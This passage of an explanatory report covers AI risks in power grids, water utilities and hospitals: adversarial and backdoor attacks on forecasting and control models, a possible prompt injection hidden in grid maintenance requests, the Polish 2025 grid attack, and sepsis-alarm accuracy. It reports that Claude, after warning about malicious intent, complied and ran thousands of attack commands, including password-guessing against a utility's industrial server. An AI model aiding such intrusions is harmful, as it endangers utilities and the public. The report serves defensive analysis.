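| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The researchers simulated the effects of these errors on a power system with seven generators, a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts and demand of 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts. When the attacker pushed the forecast down, the simulated operator scheduled too few generators. Over ten weeks, it had to cut off some customers on 27 percent of days under the substitute attack and 31 percent under the query attack. At some point on at least 85 percent of days, the scheduled generators could not raise their output fast enough.

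Pushing the forecast up was less harmful but still expensive, because the operator started generators it did not need. On some days this added four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000, or roughly a fifth of a day's spending.

The simulated operator kept a spinning reserve of 3 percent of forecast demand, which was too small to absorb such errors. If true demand is 9,000 megawatts and the forecast is 8,000, the reserve covers only 240 megawatts of the 1,000-megawatt shortfall. The false forecast also reduces the reserve slightly, because the operator calculates the reserve from the forecast.

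But the simulated operator could use only the generators it had scheduled the day before, while a real Swiss operator could buy power from neighbouring countries or start hydroelectric plants within minutes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small temperature changes can badly distort a forecast, but much weaker evidence of how often customers would lose power.

Checking one weather service against another would catch some of this tampering, unless both services relied on the same false observations. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, Google's AI weather model. By altering less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, they could make it predict false heat waves and storms or miss real ones. Even under ideal conditions, the detection methods they tried caught fewer than 3.1 percent of the alterations.

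The researchers assumed that the attacker had a full copy of the model, which is realistic because developers publish most leading weather models. But they altered the data after observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations had been merged, so they did not show that false data from one hacked satellite would survive the merging. They also did not test how the false weather would affect a demand forecast.

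An attacker could also tamper with the forecasting model before anyone uses it. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies backdoors, a form of data poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its inputs. Comparing weather services would not reveal a backdoor, because the weather data could be accurate.

### City networks have fewer sensors

The high-voltage grid, which carries power between regions, has many more meters than unknowns, and the check on residuals depends on that surplus. The distribution networks that carry power through a city have far more branches and fewer live sensors. In the substation example, removing the total meter leaves two readings for two unknowns. Any pair of readings then gives a residual of zero, so an attacker needs to alter only one meter. Operators of city networks often fill the gaps with typical or forecast demand, so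 a false forecast can also distort their estimate of current conditions.

After a power cut, operators use demand forecasts to plan how to reconnect customers in stages, keeping each stage within what the network can supply. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes how altered weather data could make the demand forecast too low, so that the plan reconnects too many customers and fails.

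Fewer people depend on any one part of a city network, so a mistake there usually does less damage than one on the high-voltage grid. That protection is weaker if a company installs the same control software in many neighbourhoods. Attackers can also reach the equipment, as they did at Polish wind and solar plants in December 2025.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tested a controller trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated city network with 123 connection points. Once an hour, the controller set the solar inverters, batteries, capacitors and transformers to keep voltages within their normal range. An attacker with full knowledge of the controller altered its voltage readings by up to a tenth of the normal voltage. The attack raised violations of the voltage limits from 650 to 5,437, or from about one every two hours to more than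 four an hour.

A change of a tenth is large, since American utilities normally keep customers' voltage within about 5 percent of its nominal value. A simple plausibility check would therefore catch many of the false readings. Chung and Zhang instead trained the controller on readings altered by attacks, and report that it then kept voltages stable in their simulations.

Learned controllers for the high-voltage grid have also been tested largely in simulation. Grid operators helped to design the tests in *RL2Grid* (2025), but these run on a simulator. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the gap between such simulators and real networks, and finds that the controllers struggled when an adversary interfered. None of these experiments shows what an attack would do to a network with its own protective equipment and staff.

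### Reserves, relays and operators' judgement

Real operators keep more kinds of reserve than the 3 percent in the Swiss simulation. They typically hold enough to survive the sudden loss of their largest power station, and this reserve also covers a false forecast that is wrong by a similar amount. If demand at 9 am is already well above the forecast, staff also have a warning and can start more stations before the evening peak. A false state estimate gives no such warning, because the false readings hide the real situation.

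People can also notice crude tampering. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) altered the inputs to an electricity price forecast and found that large alterations were easy for a person to spot on a graph. Smaller ones could go unnoticed, but they caused smaller errors.

Protective relays are the strongest independent limit. A relay measures the current and voltage at its own equipment and opens a circuit breaker if either goes outside a set range, often within a tenth of a second. It does not use the forecast or the state estimate, so if false readings led the operator to overload line 1 in the earlier example, a relay could still disconnect the line before it was damaged.

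But the power that line 1 was carrying would then move to other lines, which might overload in turn. This happened across the northeastern United States and Ontario on August 14, 2003, with no attacker and no AI. The regional coordinator's state estimator was not working properly for most of that afternoon, partly because an analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix a fault and forgotten to turn them back on. At the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, alarm software had failed, and staff did not realize it for more than an hour. They received phone calls about trouble on the network but saw no alarms on their screens.

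Several lines sagged into trees and shut down. Relays then disconnected one overloaded line after another, in some cases because heavy loading produced readings like those of a distant short circuit. Within minutes the blackout covered an area with about 50 million people. Each relay protected its own equipment but could not account for how the disconnection would affect the rest of the grid. An accurate state estimate therefore matters even on a network with good relays.

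Engineers are considering AI for relays too. PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a committee of protection engineers, lists as an emerging use neural networks that detect faults with very low current. Conventional relays can miss such faults, so these networks could help. But they should work alongside the ordinary relay, because a relay that depended on a learned model would be a less independent limit on other AI.

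### Disconnecting customers is also harmful

If supply still falls short, operators can order load shedding, a last resort that cuts off some customers to save the rest of the network. Relays also shed load automatically, in blocks, if the frequency falls too far.

Texas had to do this in February 2021. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) gives the typical winter peak as 57 gigawatts and the planners' extreme case as 67, but actual demand reached 69. The bigger problem was that the cold had disabled many power stations and much of the gas supply. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, power stations could have begun disconnecting to protect themselves, and the whole Texas grid might have gone down, possibly for weeks.

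Load shedding was therefore the right decision, but more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days in freezing weather. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold. Utilities also cut power to some gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse.

An attacker who makes the operator schedule too little power can cause harm even when every protective device works correctly. Power cuts also spread the harm to other services, as when San Francisco's traffic signals went dark.

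### AI in control rooms today

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) uses a tool based on language models to check requests to take power stations and lines out of service for maintenance. In 2025, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described the tool in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* as a pilot whose suggestions would be advisory. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account by the tool's vendor, OATI, Khuhro reports that it is now in regular use. Each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and staff make the final decisions.

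CAISO staff were working about 40 hours a day in total on some 700 new requests, or less than four minutes on each. They may be tempted to focus on the requests that the software flags and skim the rest, which would contain any errors it missed. At a 2026 industry panel on AI in grid operations, where CAISO presented the tool alongside other organizations' projects, a questioner asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing AI with older methods and keeping people as a second check. Khuhro does not say how many errors CAISO's tool misses.

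Latitude Media reported that the software runs in OATI's own data centres, so CAISO's data does not leave that network. This protects confidentiality but would not stop prompt injection. Many companies submit maintenance requests, and one of them, or someone using a password stolen from it, could hide an instruction to the language model in the text of a request.

Bad data can last a long time even without an attacker. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, traced most of its market price anomalies to wrong inputs in the software that dispatches power stations. Its rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months, so it is developing a machine-learning detector. That detector would need good examples, but ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete or inconsistent.

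Other operators may soon use AI closer to real time. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported that the U.S. Department of Energy is funding tools to help operators during live operations. New York has also audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding standards for the high-voltage grid. These standards require operators to assess the condition of their networks at least every 30 minutes and to have procedures for dealing with poor-quality data, whether or not they use AI. NERC's cybersecurity standards also restrict where operators can run critical software. ERCOT says some definitions in the cybersecurity standards may need to change before it can make proper use of cloud computing, which many machine learning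 projects rely on.

ERCOT also warns that data nobody previously considered sensitive may need more security once a model uses it for critical decisions. The temperature forecasts in the Swiss experiment are an example. But NERC's standards mostly apply to equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, so they leave out most of the city networks where false readings are hardest to detect.

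## Attacks on utilities, and attackers who use AI

On December 29, 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers disabled control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and broke into two plants that supply heat and electricity. Any AI managing these sites would have depended on the equipment they destroyed, though they did not need to attack an AI model. A few weeks later, an intruder in Mexico used commercial AI models to look for a way into a water utility's control systems.

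### What the attackers reached in Poland

Wind and solar farms feed electricity into the network through substations that are normally unstaffed. The local network operator monitors each substation through a remote terminal unit, a controller that sends out readings and carries out commands. The January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber incident teams, describes how the attackers disabled these units. They loaded corrupted software onto some, which made them restart repeatedly, and erased the files on others. They also wiped some of the computers that display a substation's condition.

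The farms kept generating, but the network companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access that they might have stopped generation too. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time.

The larger of the two heat and power plants supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network as early as spring 2025, though CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people who attacked in December. On December 29 the attackers launched a program that destroys files, and it started running on more than 100 computers. The antivirus software missed it, but a second security product stopped it when it began to change decoy files that the product had placed on the computers. A modified version failed later that day.

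The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, became public only in August 2026. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped the plant's industrial controllers at about 7 am, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment. Staff began restoring the controllers from backups around half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, and kept the outage short.

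The plant's managers at first assumed that one of the contractors working there that day had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks. The investigation took more than three months, partly because resetting the controllers had erased their logs.

No customers lost heat or electricity. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports this for the farms and the large plant, and CERT Polska confirms it for the smaller plant.

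### Default passwords and a trusted mobile network

The attackers mostly used ordinary weaknesses. Every farm had a remote-access device that could be reached from the internet and required only a password to log in. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts at several sites, so one stolen password may give access to many of them. CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attackers first got in, because the attackers had erased the devices' records. Once inside, they found many controllers that still had the manufacturer's default password.

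Changing the default password protected some of the display computers. The attackers logged in to and wiped the machines on which an installer had left the default in place. They tried to guess the password on the others, failed, and left those machines undamaged.

At two sites the attackers also disabled protective relays, which would normally limit the damage from a bad AI decision. The relays were on the same network as the rest of the substation and had a default account that the manufacturer's recommended setup would have closed. A relay provides much less independent protection if an intruder can reach it by the same route as the equipment it protects.

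Attackers reached the smaller heat and power plant through a wind farm, using a private mobile network that the local network company ran to communicate with its sites. The company had restricted how its own systems exchanged data with each farm but had set no rules for managing the farm's mobile router. Devices on the private network could also connect to one another, although many needed to reach only the company. One of these devices was a controller at the heat plant with a default password.

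CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route. It found the same arrangement at many Polish organizations and believes it is widespread abroad. It recommends that a plant trust a private mobile network no more than the internet unless the plant can verify the network's security. A city that connects traffic signals or pumps this way could check for the same problem.

### Two attributions

CERT Polska concluded that the servers and hacked routers used in the attack largely matched those of a group called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which Paganini links to Russia's security service, the FSB. If that is right, it is the first destructive attack publicly attributed to the group.

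In *ELECTRUM*, the industrial security company Dragos instead attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to the group that attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. Dragos calls this group ELECTRUM, and it overlaps with one that others call Sandworm. Western governments link Sandworm to Russian military intelligence, a different agency from the FSB. The security company ESET also attributed the attack to Sandworm, with medium confidence, according to *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

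CERT Polska found some similarities between the file-destroying program and Sandworm's earlier tools, but thought them too general to identify the group. It could not rule out that Sandworm had taken part. Both attributions point to the Russian state, and which group was responsible matters more to governments deciding how to respond than to a utility deciding which passwords to change.

### What the attack means for AI that manages wind and solar farms

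Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* calls the attack on Poland's grid the first major coordinated attack on many small energy sites at once. Automatic management is most useful at small sites, because no company can afford to staff hundreds of substations. Software might forecast each site's output, decide how much the site should produce and send it a command. The site's readings and the software's commands both pass through the remote terminal unit, so destroying the unit stops both.

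A good model could estimate the missing readings from the weather, but it could not send a command over a link that is down. Suppose 30 wind farms are producing 20 megawatts each on a windy night when demand is low, and the software sends a command to halve their total output of 600 megawatts. If the links are down, the farms keep producing 600 megawatts. The network company must then reduce output elsewhere by 300 megawatts or send crews to the substations.

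Continuing to generate was a good safe state for the Polish farms in cold weather, when customers needed the electricity, but it would be a worse one on a night of surplus wind. An operator that uses AI to control many small sites therefore needs to decide in advance what each site should do when it loses contact, and program that response into the site itself.

The attackers could also have left the equipment running and sent false data, which would have been harder to notice than silence.

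AI played a small part on the attackers' side. On the same day, they ran a different file-destroying script at a manufacturing company, and CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of it. The script overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but this was much slower than overwriting the whole file.

### The water utility in Monterrey

AI was far more useful to an intruder who broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes the break-in as part of a campaign against Mexican government organizations that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The attacker has not been identified.

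Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker told Anthropic's model Claude to explore the utility's office network, without mentioning control systems. Claude found a server that passes data between the industrial equipment and the office computers, and classed it as a valuable target. It found that only a password protected the login page, read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

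Claude also wrote most of the attacker's tools, including a 17,000-line program, and revised them when something failed. A separate program for controlling hacked computers went from basic to polished within two days. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

Claude's safeguards delayed the attacker but did not stop the campaign. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic later banned the accounts. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, links similar use of Claude and GPT-4.1 to activity that other researchers reported in June 2026. If that was the same attacker, the ban did not end the operation.

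### How investigators know what the AI did

Researchers at the Israeli company Gambit Security recovered material from servers that the attacker controlled, according to Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*. Investigators usually have to infer an intruder's methods from traces on the victim's computers. Dragos examined more than 350 of the recovered items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

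The accounts still differ on basic facts. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organizations besides the utility, while Check Point counts nine. Check Point describes a single operator, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. Live Science also quotes a figure of 195 million stolen identities. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total probably includes duplicates or people who have died.

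The recovered scripts are good evidence of what the models did, but weaker evidence of how much the models helped the attacker. Dragos says Claude identified the industrial server within hours of the attacker entering the office network, and that this normally takes considerably longer by hand. This claim compares one intrusion with a general impression of others. Dragos also sells monitoring for industrial networks, and it recommends more monitoring in response.

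Its main argument is still plausible. Far more criminals can break into office networks than understand pumps or substations, and AI can supply some of the missing knowledge. Suppose two of every 100 intruders in utilities' office networks would recognize a control system and try to enter it. If AI helped all 100 recognize it and half decided to try, there would be 50 attempts instead of two, with no increase in office break-ins. Most might fail at the login page, as this one did, but the default passwords in Poland show that some would get in.

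Dragos has not seen AI autonomously break into and disrupt infrastructure in its investigations. It also says the models gave the Monterrey attacker no new techniques for attacking industrial equipment.

### What attackers can do in December 2026

Live Science names GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, as one of the models used in Mexico. Newer models are much better at breaking into networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute on December 1, reports a test on the institute's hardest simulated network, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company until April 2026, when Anthropic's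 Claude Mythos Preview did.

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Someone using the public version would find it harder to attack a real company.

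Safeguards on closed models may not hold attackers back for long. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's restrictions. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could appear in the first half of 2027. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

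Real attacks so far look less advanced than the test. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but the NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

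That finding describes what ordinary attackers were doing in the autumn, while the institute's test shows what the strongest models can do without restrictions. The NCSC responded to the test with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. A utility that plans only for the attacks of last autumn may therefore be unprepared for attackers who use the strongest models.

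The NCSC said in November that organizations in several sectors had reported attacks of this kind. The same month, it warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). Such attacks need not cut off any service. An attack on a power company's email could count, but would not by itself threaten the electricity supply.

### From an office network to control equipment

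Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, describes the simulated network, called Zero Energy, as the IT network of a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research, not of an energy company. The result is still relevant to utilities because intruders often start in office systems. At the large Polish heat and power plant, the intruders took control of the accounts that manage the company's computers and looked for machines whose names suggested industrial control.

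*Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that industrial and medical devices often share parts of a network with office equipment. An AI that can take over the office equipment might therefore already be able to send messages to an industrial controller.

The test did not measure whether an attacker would know what to send, which is a separate skill. To overload a power line or put the wrong dose of a chemical into drinking water, an attacker has to understand that particular plant, including its alarms and independent limits. The attackers in Poland avoided this difficulty by breaking or stopping equipment instead of operating it. An office test may therefore be better evidence of the risk of a sudden shutdown than of the risk of subtle sabotage.

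The test also left out defences that worked in Poland. AISI says its simulated networks generally lack active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alerts. At the large plant, an alert from the decoy files stopped the destruction on more than 100 computers. At the smaller one, staff used backups to get the plant running again before customers noticed.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant and find weaknesses. Claude greatly shortened the process. Because specialists directed the work, the project does not show what an attacker with no industrial knowledge could achieve with the same model.

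Defenders of such plants are less able to speed up, because a software fix that an office can install within days may have to wait for a plant's next planned shutdown. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that owners should therefore concentrate on removing equipment from the internet, which they can do on their own schedule. That would have helped in Poland, where every farm's remote-access device was open to login attempts from anywhere in the world. It would not have been enough to protect the smaller heat plant, whose controller was never on the public internet.

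## Hospitals: a sepsis alarm that missed most cases

A hospital alarm that fails to sound gives staff no visible sign of the failure, unlike the stopped turbine at the Polish heat plant, which staff could see even though they misjudged the cause. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, had missed two-thirds of the cases at their hospitals. By then, it had been on the market for about three years, and hundreds of American hospitals had installed it.

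### How the alarm reads a patient's record

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, the organ-damaging reaction to infection, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a 4 percent rise in mortality for each hour treatment is delayed. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that survival falls by up to 8 percent an hour. Early signs such as fever and a fast pulse are easy to misread because many other illnesses cause them.

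Many American hospitals keep their patient records in software made by Epic Systems. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, gives a fixed weight to each relevant item in the record, such as the patient's age, temperature, laboratory results and drug orders. The resulting score runs from 0 to 100, and the model recalculates it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses its own threshold for alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two Houston hospitals where the alert was a pop-up that appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart.

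### The test at Michigan

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, from December 2018 to October 2019. They counted a sepsis score of 6 or higher as an alert.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 18 percent of all stays but only 33 percent of those with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12 percent, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. On an average day, it flagged about 22 new patients, of whom nearly three had sepsis or later developed it.

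Doctors had already given prompt antibiotics to most of those three. Over the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged. Jercich describes them in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* as 7 percent of the patients clinicians missed, but they were 7 percent of all sepsis cases, so the model must have flagged a higher share of the missed ones.

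Researchers often summarize such a model's performance with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified it from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic had therefore trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of the federal health agencies. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but did not think its analysis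 was wrong.

The model also used signs that treatment had begun. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. At 12:15 the order raises the patient's score above the alert threshold, and at 3 pm the patient's organs have deteriorated enough to meet the formal criteria for sepsis. Measured against those criteria, the alert came almost three hours early, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis 15 minutes before it.

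Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). They recalculated the model's performance using only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, then using only scores from before any sign of treatment, such as antibiotics, fluids or certain blood tests.

| Scores included | AUC | Cases caught | Positive predictive value |
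|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Staff could have done as well as the last row by picking patients at random, since 4.9 percent of all the patients had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggested that the model was "cribbing doctors' suspicions". Patients' records also contain less information early on, which may explain part of the fall. But in 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so an alarm that depends on their orders would usually come too late to tell them anything new.

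The Epic sepsis model's performance also varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the studies' results came from real differences rather than chance.

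In Houston, 550 of 5,433 patients with sepsis, or 10 percent, had an alert in the six hours before sepsis began. Ostermayer and colleagues report 14.7 percent, but their figure excludes patients whose alert came at another time. The median warning time was zero minutes. The requirement to open the chart may have delayed some alerts, which would be a fault of the installation rather than the model.

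### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic told Jercich that the Michigan team had tested a hypothetical configuration with a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. But Michigan Medicine had chosen a threshold of 6 for its own alerts, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed the same 1,709 cases and probably more.

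Epic's better argument was that the model could have helped the 183 patients whose treatment was late. Whether that justifies the alarm depends on how much time staff would spend on the other 6,788 flagged patients. Later in 2021, Epic also cited a randomized trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. In the trial, pharmacists as well as doctors in the emergency department saw the warnings, and patients got antibiotics sooner. Even a mediocre detector may help if staff are ready to act on its warnings.

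Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients, and it predicts sepsis by an international definition, Sepsis-3, which requires both organ damage and a suspected infection. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review), the company said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

The new version is clearly better. A 2025 study of MetroHealth's emergency department measured an AUC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then compared both versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had each retrained the new model. To make results comparable across the health systems, they set the threshold in each so that the model caught 60 percent of cases.

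| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The thresholds are the best argument for local validation, which tests the alarm on a hospital's own patients before it goes live. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, with no on-screen warning that it was missing the rest.

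These results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the model had a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they are included, the model caught only about 42 percent of cases at the threshold of 14.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston, so that its scores could not influence care. Among 198,494 encounters, they found 5,832 cases of sepsis by one standard definition, 3,881 by another and 2,366 by a third. The model's AUCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. A vendor and a hospital could therefore correctly report different figures for the same model and patients.

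Performance mostly held up when the researchers excluded scores from after treatment began. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, however, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. The new model seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one, but it may still depend on them to some extent.

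### TREWS, an alarm associated with fewer deaths

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has had more encouraging results. About 2,000 staff at five sites used it over two years, according to Scientific American. A 2022 study looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7 percent, as Physician's Weekly reported.

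All these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Staff may have responded faster when sepsis was obvious or the ward was quiet. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but such adjustments rarely account for everything.

TREWS differed from Epic's first model in design and use. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how its developers, after feedback from clinicians, made it wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting. This makes an alert more believable but reduces the warning time. TREWS also allowed for existing illnesses that can look like sepsis. It raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, or about 7 percent, compared with 18 percent for Epic's model at Michigan. Staff entered an evaluation for 89 percent of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those.

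Accuracy alone may not explain TREWS's success. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, considers the clinicians' part in the design a major reason, but concedes that the two systems also differed in training data and institutional support. Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of the TREWS work, received US clearance for a sepsis device in April 2026. In the validation study, which Innolitics (2026) reproduces, the device flagged 185 of 233 patients with sepsis and 784 patients without it. About 19 percent of the flagged patients therefore had sepsis, which is within the range of Epic's new model.

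According to CIDRAP, the company calls it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The study only weakly supports that claim, because it counted flags as correct if they came up to 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis.

Randomized evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand where 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60 percent under usual care. These alerts changed what staff did, unlike those in the Copenhagen emergency-call trial.

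### Drift, and a surge of alerts in the pandemic

A model can also get worse after a hospital has tested it. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) measured this drift in a neural network trained on public hospital records, using the same kinds of data as Epic's model. Over a decade, the network's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, barely better than chance. The network was a reconstruction, so Epic's own model may have drifted differently. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the new version, but they followed it for less than six months.

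Sudden changes are easier to see. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the old model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent.

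Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so many healthier patients were no longer there. If only patients without alerts had left, the share would have risen to about 14 percent. The rest of the rise came from 410 extra alerts a day. Many of those may have been correct, since COVID-19 patients were often very ill, but the researchers did not measure accuracy. The extra alerts made the same work for nurses whether or not they were correct. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

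### Alarm fatigue

Learning to ignore frequent alarms is usually called alarm fatigue. Sepsis is far more common in hospitals than guns are in schools, so at the same error rates, a smaller share of sepsis alarms would be false. But a model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes has many chances to be wrong about the same patient.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They found six false alerts for every correct one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second figure is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. The hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients, and retraining might have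 improved it.

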